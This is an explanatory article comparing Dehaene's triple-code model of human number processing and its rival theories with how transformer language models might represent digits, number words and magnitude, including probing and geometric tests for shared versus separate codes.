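# The triple-code model of number processing and its possible analogues in transformers

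## What is the triple-code model, and how does a transformer handle numbers?

The triple-code model is a theory in cognitive psychology of how people represent numbers. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed it in 1992 in "Varieties of numerical abilities", and three years later he and the neurologist Laurent Cohen added an account of where in the brain each part might be. According to the theory, an educated adult can represent a number such as 42 in three forms: as a sequence of words ("forty-two"), as a string of digits ("42"), or as a sense of roughly how large the quantity is. The brain can translate between these forms, and different tasks use different ones. In *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025) still describe the model as the most prevalent explanation of how the brain processes numbers.

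Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, also handle numbers in several written forms. They can spell out "42", judge whether it exceeds 38, and complete the sentence "six times seven is". Researchers can therefore ask of these networks, as Dehaene asked of people, whether words, digits and magnitude have separable internal forms or share one. Language-model research has cited the triple-code model since at least 2018, when Spithourakis and Riedel referred to it in *Numeracy for Language Models*, a study of how well such models predict numbers in text.

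### The three codes and their tasks

In the verbal code, a number is a sequence of words with a grammatical structure. For example, "forty-two" is a tens word followed by a ones word. Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, describes this code as the means of accessing memorised arithmetic that people can recite, such as "nine times nine, eighty-one".

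The Arabic-digit code represents a number as an ordered string of identified digits. Dehaene named it the visual Arabic number form, by analogy with the "visual word form" that neuropsychologists posit for reading. People use this code to calculate with long numbers and to tell odd from even by the last digit, such as the 2 in 12.

The magnitude code contains no symbols at all. Here 42 is a hump of activation on an internal number line, and the hump spills over onto the neighbouring numbers. The more two humps overlap, the more alike the two quantities are. Dehaene (2001), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Numeracy*, has this line obey Fechner's law, a rule from the psychology of perception by which sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. In the simplest version the number n sits at the point log n, so the gap between two numbers depends on their ratio:

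log a − log b = log(a/b)

Two well-known effects follow. In the distance effect, people compare two numbers more slowly and make more errors when the numbers are closer together. In the size effect, larger numbers are harder to compare than smaller ones the same distance apart. Faye, Jacquin-Courtois and colleagues (2019) illustrate the size effect in *Numerical cognition* with the pairs 4 and 5, and 18 and 19. Both pairs differ by one, but in natural logarithms the first pair is 0.22 apart and the second only 0.05.

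Dots on a screen can evoke a magnitude, just as a numeral can. Faye and colleagues describe the magnitude code as preverbal and say that it gives the two symbolic codes their meaning.

| Code | Tasks that use it | Proposed brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Counting; recalling memorised addition and multiplication facts | Language areas of the left hemisphere |
| Arabic-digit | Recognising and writing digits; multi-digit calculation; judging odd or even | Lower visual areas (ventral occipito-temporal cortex) in both hemispheres |
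| Magnitude | Comparison; estimation; approximate calculation; most subtraction | Inferior parietal areas in both hemispheres, around a groove called the intraparietal sulcus |

Dehaene reduces the theory to three hypotheses: people can manipulate numbers mentally in three formats, procedures exist for translating directly from one format to another, and each calculation procedure has a fixed set of input and output codes. The third hypothesis does the most to make the theory testable, because without it anyone could explain any pattern of performance after the fact by picking whichever code suited the result. It also distinguishes the theory from the one Dehaene was arguing against. In that theory, the psychologist Michael McCloskey proposed that people first convert every numeral, whatever its notation, into a single abstract meaning and do all further work on that.

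A number's format is how it is presented, while its code is how a person represents it mentally, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Examining the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition*, Skagenholt, Träff and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 46 adults as they picked the larger of two numbers. The numbers appeared as digits in one task, number words in another and dots in a third, and the researchers matched each task to one of the codes. But Dehaene assigns this kind of comparison to the magnitude code in all three cases, so digits and words differ only in how they are converted to that code. Skagenholt and colleagues did expect the magnitude region to be active in all three tasks. Similarly, if "42" and "forty-two" produce different activity in a language model, that difference alone doesn't show that the model uses two codes.

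### The paths between them

In Dehaene and Cohen's model, a two-way path connects every pair of codes in the left hemisphere. Dehaene calls the direct route between digits and words "asemantic" because it converts "42" to "forty-two" without using the quantity 42 represents. The semantic route converts the digits to a magnitude first, and then the magnitude to a word.

The semantic route is the less accurate of the two. In *Number processing in pure alexia*, a study of two patients who had lost the ability to read words, Cohen and Dehaene (1995) suggest that a small number evokes a magnitude precise enough to pick out one word, while most large numbers do not. The approximate magnitude of 42 fits "forty-one" nearly as well as "forty-two", so a person who can use only the semantic route should read 4 aloud quite well and 42 badly. Cohen and Dehaene allow exceptions for round numbers, famous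 dates and other numerals with their own associations.

The right hemisphere has the digit and magnitude codes and a path between them, but no verbal code. Fibres crossing between the hemispheres connect each of these codes to the same code in the left hemisphere. If a lesion or an operation cuts the fibres, the right hemisphere should still be able to tell which of two digits is larger, but not to name either. Dehaene reports this pattern in split-brain patients. Regions in the frontal lobe and the anterior cingulate (an area on the brain's inner surface) hold the goal of the task and select the path that suits it.

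Dehaene and colleagues revised the model's anatomy in 2003. According to Duricy and colleagues, the revision kept the intraparietal sulcus as the region for quantity and added two other areas in the parietal lobe: the left angular gyrus, for arithmetic facts in verbal memory, and a region further back and higher up, for shifting attention along the number line.

The psychological claim does not depend on any of these locations. Cohen and Dehaene write that the theory began as "a purely psychological construct", and that they linked its parts to brain areas after neuropsychologists had begun using it to interpret patient cases. If the claim did depend on brain areas, it would make little sense to compare the model with a transformer.

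### Three tasks, step by step

To read 42 aloud, a reader identifies the two digits and their order, then turns them into words. *Breaking down number syntax* (Dotan, Friedmann and Dehaene, 2014) divides this conversion into smaller steps. The reader registers each digit's place, so that the 4 counts as tens, and then chooses a word for each digit according to its place, so that the 4 becomes "forty" rather than "four". Finally, the reader joins the words, adding a linking word if the language requires one. Hebrew speakers, for example, say the equivalent of "forty and two". The reader retrieves the sounds of the words only after these steps. None of this involves the number's magnitude. The 2014 paper describes a patient, an engineer who had suffered a stroke, who could name digits and repeat two-digit numbers he heard, but mostly read a numeral like 47 as "four, seven". He could still compare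 two-digit numbers.

To decide whether 42 exceeds 38, a person converts each numeral into a magnitude and compares the two positions on the number line. The ratio 42/38 is about 1.11, which puts the positions 0.10 apart in natural logarithms, so this comparison should be fairly slow. Dehaene argues that people compare magnitudes even though comparing the tens digits would be quicker. When they judge whether a number is larger or smaller than 65, they take longer over 59 than over 51, though the first digit settles both cases. A person who answers by pressing a button can do the whole task without the verbal code, which would represent the numbers as "forty-two" and "thirty-eight".

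A person recalls 6 times 7 through words rather than by operating on quantities. They turn the problem into the phrase "six times seven", which triggers "forty-two", much as the first half of a proverb brings on the second. Dehaene attributes this process to a loop between the left cortex and two deeper structures, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. In *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe*, Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues (2000) call these links automatic verbal associations. To write the answer down, the person uses the direct route to convert "forty-two" back to "42".

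Subtraction works differently, because schools do not drill subtraction tables in the same way. To solve 9 − 6, a person converts both numbers into magnitudes, subtracts one from the other, and passes the result to the language system for naming. Addition falls in between, since someone may know 6 + 5 by heart or go through ten, as 6 + 4 + 1. Cohen and colleagues concede that people can memorise a few subtractions and can check a product by calculating. But they claim that ordinary adults multiply and subtract using mechanisms different enough that brain damage can remove either ability and leave the other largely intact.

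### How "42" and "forty-two" enter a transformer

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The transformer receives these tokens rather than the characters themselves. Each token has an arbitrary identification number, so the number assigned to the token "42" has no arithmetical relation to 42.

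Developers choose how a tokenizer splits numbers, and their choices differ. OpenAI's GPT-2 used a vocabulary based on how often character sequences occur in text, so a common number got one token while the next number might be split into two irregular pieces. Meta's Llama 2 makes every digit a separate token, so 42 becomes "4" and "2". GPT-4 and Llama 3 group up to three digits at a time, starting from the left, so 42 is a single token and 1234 becomes "123" and "4".

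Each scheme poses a different problem for the network. With single digits, the token "4" is the same in 4, 42 and 3400, and the network must infer from the surrounding tokens whether it means four, forty or four hundred. With groups of three, nothing in the input shows that the token "42" contains a 4 and a 2. If the network represents the last digit of 42, it has learned to do so from how such numbers occur in text. Grouping from the left adds another complication, since the token "123" contributes 1,230 to 1234 and 123,000 to 123456.

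Tokenizers give number words no special treatment. A tokenizer may split "forty-two" into "forty", "-" and "two", or into other pieces, and it usually has different tokens for a word with a capital letter or a preceding space. So in models that group digits, the word form can arrive already divided into tens and ones, while "42" arrives whole. For a human reader, by contrast, the digit string shows the base-ten structure most plainly.

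The network looks up each token in a table and retrieves its embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which training has adjusted. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the transformer keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, extracts something from each, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. Then come the MLP units (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron"), which work on one token at a time. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. In outline:

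stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP units

A large model repeats this over dozens of layers. It then compares the last token's vector with a vector for every token in the vocabulary to get a probability for each possible next token. It writes "forty-two" one token at a time, adding each chosen token to the text before predicting the next.

Attention in these language models reaches only backwards, so the stream at "forty" cannot contain information from the "two" that follows. The network can have the whole number in one place only from the last piece onwards, which is why researchers often measure there. The same is true of 42 when the tokenizer splits it into digits.

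A transformer must keep digits and number words somewhat separate. The tokens "42" and "forty" have different rows in the embedding table, and the network must give them different output probabilities to write whichever one the text calls for. It is an open question whether the two formats share a representation in the layers between the embedding and the output.

### Looking inside

Four terms recur in research on those layers. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that represents an interpretable property, such as "last digit is 2". The further the stream points in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

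A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To look for magnitude, for instance, they might fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is close to log n, where x is the activation vector for the number n. If the probe works on numbers it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

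Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. Researchers run the model on "Is 42 greater than 38?" and copy its activations at the token "42". They then run it on "Is 31 greater than 38?", replace the activations at "31" with the copied ones, and see whether the answer changes from no to yes. If it does, the answer depends on something the copied activations carried.

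A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLP units that a model uses for a task. The closest equivalent in Dehaene's theory is the whole path a task follows from the input code to the output code.

### What can carry over from people to networks

Of Dehaene's three codes, the Arabic-digit code is visual and the verbal code is tied to speech. A text-only transformer has neither sight nor hearing, and it receives both digits and words as token IDs. For such a network, "code" can only mean an internal representation that researchers can distinguish from others and that has its own uses. The embedding table already gives "42" and "forty-two" different vectors, so a difference in activity between them is evidence of separate codes only if the network also uses them differently.

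In this sense, the theory's hypotheses can be applied to transformers. A network might convert digits into words by a direct route or by a semantic route that uses its representation of magnitude. Altering that representation would make the network write a different number if it used the semantic route, but would not affect the words if it used the direct one. The network might also compare numbers with one set of components and recall multiplication facts with another. A transformer's design doesn't determine any of this in advance, because every layer can use everything in the residual stream.

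Much of the case for a human magnitude code rests on response times, which show a distance effect: people take longer to compare close numbers, such as 8 and 9, than distant ones, such as 2 and 9. A transformer has no comparable response time, because it puts each token through the same number of layers whatever the numbers are. A distance effect in a transformer would have to appear in its errors, in the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or in the distance between its vectors for two numbers.

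The magnitude code also has different origins in people and transformers. Dehaene holds that people share it with other animals and have it before they have words, so a child attaches numerals to an existing sense of quantity. A text-only transformer starts with no such sense. It has to learn any representation of magnitude from how people write about numbers, and there is no particular reason for that representation to be approximate, logarithmic, or more basic than the symbols. Networks that also take in images are a partial exception, because they can receive pictures of three apples as well as the numeral 3.

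## How well does the triple-code model hold for people?

Psychologists still disagree about parts of the triple-code model, so it is important to know which parts have good support before looking for them in a transformer. Most of the disagreement is about format, specifically how long the difference between "42" and "forty-two" continues to affect what a reader does with the number.

### The rival models

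In McCloskey's abstract modular model, the format of a number affects only how people take it in and produce it. *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* (Myers and Szücs, 2015) describes the model as three systems around a single abstract representation: one for comprehension, one for calculation, and one for production, which converts the result into whichever format the person needs. Under this model, people can read 42 aloud only by way of the abstract representation, because there is no other path.

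The psychologists Jamie Campbell and James Clark proposed nearly the opposite, an encoding-complex model with no central representation. In this model, people have a network of format-specific representations, such as the look of a digit or the sound of a word, which activate one another. Any of them can take part in understanding, calculating or answering, so the format of a sum can affect every stage of solving it.

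Lisa Cipolotti and Brian Butterworth proposed a multi-route model in 1995, after studying a patient who was good at calculation but poor at transcoding. Like McCloskey's model, it has a central representation of a number's meaning, but it adds direct routes from one format to another.

Dehaene's model has a direct route, like Cipolotti and Butterworth's, and format-specific codes, like Campbell and Clark's. But for comparison and estimation, Dehaene agrees with McCloskey that every format leads to the same magnitude code, which keeps no trace of the original format.

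Response times can separate some of these models, as Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009) explain in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*. Suppose people compare numbers written as digits or as words, at several distances. If both formats lead to one magnitude code, then

response time = time to read the format + time to compare at that distance

If digits and number words share one magnitude code, words may take longer to read, but they add the same delay whatever the distance between the numbers being compared. If people need 500 milliseconds for distant digits and 550 for close ones, they might need 600 and 650 for words. The effects of format and distance are then additive. If each format has its own magnitude code, the two effects can interact, so that the distance effect might be 50 milliseconds for digits and 20 for words. McCloskey's and Dehaene's models predict additive effects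 in comparison, and the encoding-complex model predicts interactions. Dehaene's model also allows interactions in arithmetic, because it assigns memorised facts to the verbal code.

### Evidence from brain damage

McCloskey and colleagues built their model on patients who had lost some number skills and kept others. Some could pick the answer to a calculation from a list but could not say or write it, while others could produce answers but not pick them out. One patient could compare digits but not number words, and another showed the reverse. McCloskey concluded that comprehension is a separate system with a single abstract representation, and that patients can lose access to it from just one format. But the same pattern could arise if digits and words had separate magnitude codes and each patient had lost a different one. Myers and Szücs add that a number-recognition task may measure how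 well patients read numerals rather than whether they understand them.

Campbell and Clark reanalyzed McCloskey's data on a patient who misread numerals. The wrong answers tended to resemble the right ones in numerical size, in appearance, or in being odd or even. Errors were most likely when the two numbers were alike in more than one of these ways. In McCloskey's model, a digit's appearance should stop mattering once the patient has converted it, so it should not combine with numerical closeness to shape the spoken answer. He could still assign the visual confusions to the reading stage and the numerical ones to a later stage, so the finding is hard for his model to explain but does not refute it.

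Other patients fit Dehaene's separation of codes better. Skagenholt and colleagues mention a person with semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of meanings, who had trouble producing and understanding number words but could still judge which of two digits or dot arrays was larger. They also describe Dehaene's patient Mr M., who had damage to the right inferior parietal cortex. He read numerals and number words easily but had largely lost the ability to say which of two numbers was larger, as one would expect if people can read numbers without using the magnitude code. Yet he could still share out marbles between fictional characters, which a single magnitude code for both symbols and objects doesn't explain very well.

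Group studies of patients are less precise than single-case studies, but also less anecdotal. Faye and colleagues collected 12 of them and counted the tasks on which patients did significantly worse than matched controls. With symbols, patients with left-hemisphere damage did worse on 19 of 22 tasks, and patients with right-hemisphere damage on 14 of 40. With non-symbolic quantities such as dots, patients with left-hemisphere damage did worse on 1 of 3 tasks, and those with right-hemisphere damage on 5 of 6. Much of the left-hemisphere deficit comes from arithmetic, which the triple-code model already assigns to language areas. When Faye and colleagues looked only at judgements of magnitude with symbols, the two groups had deficits of similar size. The result for non-symbolic quantities is harder to reconcile with the model, which has a magnitude code in each hemisphere, so that one side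 can compensate for the other. Faye and colleagues suggest that the left intraparietal sulcus is more involved in processing symbols and the right one in processing non-symbolic quantities, but this is tentative because only nine of the results involve non-symbolic quantities.

The largest recent test examined exact and approximate number skills in 104 survivors of left-hemisphere strokes (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025, *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*). The researchers linked damage in particular brain areas to particular difficulties. In the approximate task, participants saw two clouds of dots for three quarters of a second and chose the one with more dots. In the exact tasks, they pointed to numerals they heard, wrote numbers from dictation and chose the answers to short calculations.

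Poor exact numeracy was associated with damage to a large cluster of language areas, including the left inferior frontal gyrus and the anterior temporal lobe (p = 0.0004). The cluster disappeared when the researchers controlled for the severity of each person's aphasia (language impairment). Poor dot comparison had no such link to aphasia. It was associated with damage in and around the intraparietal sulcus, but none of those clusters was significant after statistical correction (p ≥ 0.22).

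The study by Duricy and colleagues gives good support to the claim that exact number skills depend on language, but much weaker support to the claim about where the magnitude code is located. It also can't separate the effect of exactness from that of format, because all the exact tasks used symbols and the approximate one used dots. However, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that language areas become less active during mental addition than at rest. Duricy and colleagues reply that those sums demanded a lot of computation, whereas their own tasks relied more on simple facts and transcoding.

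### Can people go straight from digits to words?

*Adults' Arithmetic Builds on Fast and Automatic Processing of Arabic Digits* (Sasanguie and Reynvoet, 2014) tested this without asking anyone to read aloud. Each of 52 students heard a number word while seeing a digit or a set of dots on a screen, and decided whether the two matched. Someone who matches by magnitude should be slower to reject a close mismatch, such as "eight" with 9, than a distant one, such as "two" with 9.

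| What appeared with the spoken word | Close mismatch | Distant mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 659 ms | 648 ms |
| Dots | 682 ms | 632 ms |

The difference was highly significant for dots but not for digits. The two tasks used different numbers: 1, 2, 8 and 9 for digits, and 1 to 4 for dots, which people can recognise at a glance. But a distant mismatch was a gap of seven with digits and only two with dots, so a distance effect was more likely with digits. Students who matched digits to words faster also scored higher on a timed arithmetic test (a partial correlation of −0.36), but speed with dots was not significantly related to the score.

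This result suggests that people connect a spoken "eight" to the digit 8 by the direct route, without going through approximate magnitude. It does not rule out every central code, because if McCloskey's abstract representation is exact, 8 and 9 need not be harder to tell apart than 2 and 9.

Cohen Kadosh and Walsh describe an older experiment with a different result. In 1995, Dehaene and Rokny Akhavein showed people pairs such as TWO and 8 and asked whether the members were the same. When participants judged by numerical value, a distance effect appeared regardless of format. When they judged by appearance, the effect vanished for mixed pairs. So people may match a word and a digit with or without using magnitude, depending on the task. Dehaene's model allows for both, but this flexibility is a drawback because researchers using the model need to specify in advance which route each task will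 use.

Results from arithmetic are harder to reconcile with McCloskey's model. Myers and Szücs showed participants a number from 1 to 9, as a digit or a word, and then removed it. A second number then appeared with a proposed sum, and participants had to say whether the sum was correct. When the second number was a digit, their response time depended on the format of the first. If they had converted the first number to an abstract representation and stored that, as McCloskey's model proposes, its format should no longer have mattered. Dehaene's model is compatible with this result because it allows a person to hold a number in mind as a word or as digits.

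In 2004, Campbell and two colleagues found that participants more often reported recalling the answer to a simple addition when the problem appeared in digits, and working it out when the problem appeared in words. This counts somewhat against Dehaene's view that people store addition facts as verbal phrases, because a problem already in words should, if anything, trigger the phrase more easily. Familiarity may explain the difference, since hardly anyone practises sums written out in words.

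### What scanners and electrodes have found

Skagenholt and colleagues scanned people comparing digits, number words and dots, and the results partly supported the model. For a baseline, participants chose the capital from two letters. A spot in the right inferior temporal gyrus, where others had looked for a "number form area", responded more to digits than to words or dots. But it covered only two voxels (the three-millimetre cubes into which the scanner divided the brain), and the researchers found it only after enlarging the sphere they searched from 5 to 15 millimetres. Number words activated two voxels in the left inferior frontal gyrus.

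Digits and words activated a spot in the right intraparietal sulcus, but dots, which should depend most on the magnitude code, unexpectedly activated nothing there above the statistical threshold. In all three formats, the same spot in the left sulcus was more active for close pairs than for distant ones. A shared magnitude code would produce that result, but so might any region that is more active during difficult choices. Participants also responded faster to close pairs of digits than to distant ones (460 versus 483 milliseconds), which is the reverse of the usual distance effect.

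Researchers have had trouble finding a dedicated area for digits elsewhere too. Peters, De Smedt and Op de Beeck (2015), in *The neural representation of Arabic digits in visual cortex*, scanned 12 people and found that subtraction with digits activated part of the lateral occipital cortex more than subtraction with words. But words have more characters, and when a second experiment controlled for length, the region no longer responded more to digits. Strings of digits and strings of letters still produced different patterns of activity across visual areas, which suggests that the brain can distinguish digits from other characters without a separate area for them.

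Pooling studies makes the response of the intraparietal sulcus look much more consistent. Faye and colleagues combined 28 imaging studies and found activity there on both sides of the brain for symbols and for non-symbolic quantities, in both arithmetic and judgements of magnitude. No area responded reliably more to symbols than to non-symbolic quantities. Disrupting the sulcus with magnetic pulses worsened performance in most of the studies that tried it, though very few of these studies used dots. The analysis grouped digits and number words as symbols, so it can't be used to compare the two.

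The left angular gyrus, where Dehaene places verbal arithmetic facts, fits the model less well. Faye and colleagues found it active even when people compared symbols, and suggest that it also links digits to quantities. *Probing Our Built-in Calculator*, a review of brain-stimulation studies of arithmetic, supports a role for the intraparietal sulcus in subtraction but not the proposed role of the angular gyrus in recalling multiplication facts. These findings concern where the brain stores the facts, so people might still store them verbally in another area.

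Electrodes inside the brain directly record electrical activity within about a centimetre. *Investigating the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition using stereotactic electroencephalography* (Rockhill, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted such electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw or heard numbers from one to nine as digits, dots, spoken words or series of beeps. For each of 2,567 recording contacts, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish activity around the time a number was presented from activity between trials. The classifiers succeeded at 360 contacts for digits, 342 for dots, 962 for spoken words and 781 for beeps.

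Only 74 contacts passed for all four formats, which is still far more than the five or so expected if the four sets were independent. But some contacts may respond to anything that catches a patient's attention, and the classifier never had to tell one number from another. For spoken words and beeps, the classifier worked best in the superior temporal cortex, which processes sounds of every kind. The recordings therefore show where the brain responds to each format, but not whether any of those places represents how large the number is.

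### Is the magnitude code abstract?

Cohen Kadosh and Walsh deny that 7, "seven" and seven dots all activate the same magnitude code. They call a representation abstract if the neurons that code quantity are insensitive to format, and they argue that the parietal lobes mostly contain format-sensitive neurons. On their view, the digit 7 and the word "seven" activate different populations of neurons, but either population can be used to judge that seven is more than six. People's ability to understand both formats therefore doesn't show whether the formats share a magnitude code.

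Several findings favour an abstract code. In many experiments the distance effect is about the same size for digits and words. The SNARC effect, in which people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, was equally strong for digits, written words, spoken words and dice in one study. A commentary published with Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's article describes a scanning experiment in which a number flashed too briefly for participants to notice, followed by a number they had to compare. Intraparietal activity was lower when both numbers stood for the same quantity, and it made no difference whether their formats matched.

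*The Symbol Grounding Problem Revisited* describes a related experiment in which people viewed the same quantity repeatedly until the brain's response to it declined. When a new number was close in value, activity in the intraparietal sulcus stayed low, even if the format changed from dots to digits or vice versa. Because participants only had to look, this result is less open to the objection that the sulcus is active in every format because people are choosing a response.

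Cohen Kadosh and Walsh answer that much of this evidence consists of failures to find a difference, which small samples and insensitive tasks can also produce. They estimate that one voxel in a brain scan contains about 1.25 million neurons, so two separate populations within it could look like one. They also point out that most of the experiments asked people to compare numbers deliberately. People may convert numbers to a common form for such a task without storing them that way, so Cohen Kadosh and Walsh give more weight to automatic processing.

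In one experiment of this kind, Ito and Hatta (2003) asked Japanese participants to judge which of two numerals was physically larger while ignoring their values. The values interfered when the numerals were digits or kanji, which are single characters, but not when they were kana, which spell out the sound of the word. Cohen Kadosh himself shortened the pause between a response and the next number from more than 1,500 milliseconds in earlier work to 200, and found that the distance effect did then depend on format.

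A third case comes from the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words. Participants pointed to where a number belonged on a line with one dot at one end and ten at the other. The more educated participants spaced the numbers evenly when they heard Portuguese number words, but placed larger numbers closer together, in a logarithmic pattern, when they heard Mundurucu words or saw dots.

The psychologist Dana Ganor-Stern, in another of the commentaries, explains the automatic effects without separate codes. People have much more practice at getting a quantity from a digit than from a spelled-out word. The word may activate the same magnitude code, but too late to interfere with a quick judgement of size. This explanation fits the kana findings well but the Mundurucu findings less well, because the Mundurucu had time to think. They may, however, have learned at school to space Portuguese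 numbers evenly and applied that habit to the number line.

Pattern analysis avoids part of the voxel problem. It tests whether two stimuli produce similar arrangements of activity across a region's voxels, rather than measuring how active the region is. Skagenholt and colleagues report that Bulthé, De Smedt and Op de Beeck compared digits and dots this way in the intraparietal sulcus, and found that the pattern for a digit was no more similar to the pattern for the matching number of dots than to the pattern for a different number.

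Sokolowski, Hawes and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols Are Special*, measured adaptation in 45 adults and similarly concluded that the brain's responses to number symbols were largely separable from its responses to quantities. But Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, scanned 39 people with a much stronger magnet and found patterns common to both formats. Because different methods have given different results, it is too early to say whether digits and dots share a code. Most of these studies also compare symbols with dots, so they provide little evidence about how digits relate to number words.

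Recordings from single neurons come closest to the definition that Cohen Kadosh and Walsh use. Esther Kutter and colleagues made such recordings in neurosurgical patients and found some neurons tuned to symbolic numbers and different ones tuned to non-symbolic quantities, according to *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*. This is direct evidence of format-specific coding, but it comes from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, while the dispute is about the parietal cortex. The same paper reports that areas mapped with dots also respond to symbols.

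Abstract and format-specific coding can coexist, as the commentary that describes the priming experiment argues in defence of the abstract view. Researchers have recorded neurons in monkeys that are selective for both a particular quantity and a particular format, such as dots or a digit. Neurons like these could feed into a common magnitude representation, with different neurons for each format. On this account, it makes sense that experiments sometimes find effects of format, particularly because people have to learn the connection between symbols and quantities.

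*Abstract or not abstract?* (2009) argues that abstractness comes in degrees, and Piazza and Izard (2009) think the dichotomy between abstract and non-abstract doesn't fit what is known about neural coding. In *Brain neural activity patterns yielding numbers are operators, not representations*, Freeman and Kozma (2009) doubt that the pattern of activity for a stimulus represents anything in the usual sense, because in their recordings the pattern for a fixed stimulus changes with context and experience.

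In their reply, *Non-abstract numerical representations in the IPS*, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh maintain that people's number representations are not abstract by default. They had already allowed that the demands of a task may lead people to form a shared representation. The remaining disagreement is over whether the shared code is always present or formed when someone needs it. The triple-code model's verbal code and direct route are therefore better supported than its claim that one magnitude code serves every format.

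| Model | Words and digits | Magnitude | From "42" to "forty-two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract modular (McCloskey) | Differ only when a person takes in or produces a number | One abstract code for all number tasks | Always through the abstract code |
| Encoding-complex (Campbell and Clark) | Separate codes that activate each other and affect every stage | No central code; depends on format | Through links between format-specific codes |
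| Multi-route (Cipolotti and Butterworth) | Separate forms with direct links | One abstract code | Directly or through the abstract code |
| Triple-code (Dehaene) | Separate codes with different tasks | One approximate code for every format | Directly, or less accurately through magnitude |
| Format-specific magnitude (Cohen Kadosh and Walsh) | Each has its own representation of quantity | Several codes by default; a shared one if the task requires it | No particular route |

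## How could separate codes be told from a shared one?

Researchers can record every entry of a transformer's residual stream exactly, whereas brain scans blur together the neurons within each voxel. But researchers still have to decide which arrangements of vectors would count as one code and which as two, and several popular measurements cannot distinguish those arrangements.

### Merged, tagged and separate

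Let h(n, f) be the vector that a model holds at some layer for the number n in format f. In a merged representation the format has dropped out, so "7" and "seven" get the same vector:

h(n, digits) = h(n, words) = u(n)

In a tagged representation, the vector is the sum of a number part, which both formats share, and a format part, which is the same for every number:

h(n, f) = u(n) + t(f)

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) call this structure additive linearity. It means that changing one property adds the same vector, whatever the other properties are.

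In a separate representation, each format has a subspace of its own, at right angles to the other:

h(n, digits) = a(n) and h(n, words) = b(n)

The numbers may still form the same shape inside each subspace. If they do, some rotation turns every a(n) into the matching b(n).

A toy model with three dimensions and the numbers 1 to 4 is enough to try out the tests:

| Representation | Digit for n | Word for n |
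|---|---|---|
| Merged | (n, 0, 0) | (n, 0, 0) |
| Tagged | (n, 0, 0) | (n, 0, 5) |
| Separate | (n, 0, 0) | (0, n, 0) |

### What a plot can show

Researchers often start by reducing the vectors to two dimensions and plotting them. In the tagged case, the digit 1 is 5 units from the word "one" but 3 units from the digit 4, so the plot shows separate clusters of digits and words. Format accounts for five sixths of the variance among the eight points. But the step from each number to the next is (1, 0, 0) in both formats, so both represent number along exactly the same direction.

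Digits and words would occupy different regions if they had separate codes, but also if they shared a code with a tag for format. A plot that shows this split, like the one in *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), is therefore evidence against merging but doesn't favour separate codes over a tag. That plot uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together and does not preserve angles, so it can't reliably show whether two lines of numbers are parallel.

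Comparing steps is more informative than comparing positions. Subtracting the vector for "2" from the vector for "3" gives a digit step, and subtracting "two" from "three" gives a word step. Each subtraction cancels any tag. The cosine between the two steps measures whether they point the same way, and it is 1 in the merged and tagged cases and 0 in the separate one. Sonthalia and colleagues use this comparison on image models, with randomly chosen pairs of images as a baseline.

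### Training a probe on one format and testing it on the other

Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe for n to the digits alone. Weights of (1, 0, 0) and a constant of 0 give the right number for every digit. The digits never vary in the second and third dimensions, so the usual fitting methods leave those weights at zero. When applied to the words, the probe gives the right number in the merged and tagged cases, but it gives 0 for every word in the separate case.

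If the researcher fits the probe to both formats together, the weights (1, 1, 0) work in all three cases. In the separate case, the probe gets n + 0 from each digit and 0 + n from each word. It has learned two directions and added them, so its success doesn't show that the formats share anything. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a real example, in which a probe trained on decimals and scientific notation together read both very well, while probes trained on one did much worse on the other.

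Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, consider an extreme case in which each experimental condition evokes a random pattern across many neurons. A decoder trained on some trials from every condition will succeed on new trials, because a few points in a large space are easy to separate, but one trained on only some of the conditions will perform at chance on the rest. They therefore call a variable abstract only if a decoder generalises to conditions missing from its training.

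Decoding numbers successfully within each format separately is no better evidence of a shared code than decoding them from a mixture of formats. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015), a review of such tests in brain imaging, describes an experiment in which people either made or watched rock-paper-scissors gestures. From activity in one parietal region, one classifier could identify the gestures people made and another could identify those they watched, but a classifier trained on one kind did not work on the other.

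Transfer can also succeed in only one direction. Kaplan and colleagues describe a classifier that worked when trained on imagined actions and tested on performed ones, but not the reverse, and they consider such asymmetries an unresolved problem. The toy model suggests one way this could happen. If digits are at (n, 0, 0) and words at (n, n, 0), the digit probe also gives the correct value for words. But a probe fitted to words will normally weight the first two dimensions equally, as (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it gives half the correct value for digits. Testing both directions would reveal that words carry the shared code plus a component that digits lack.

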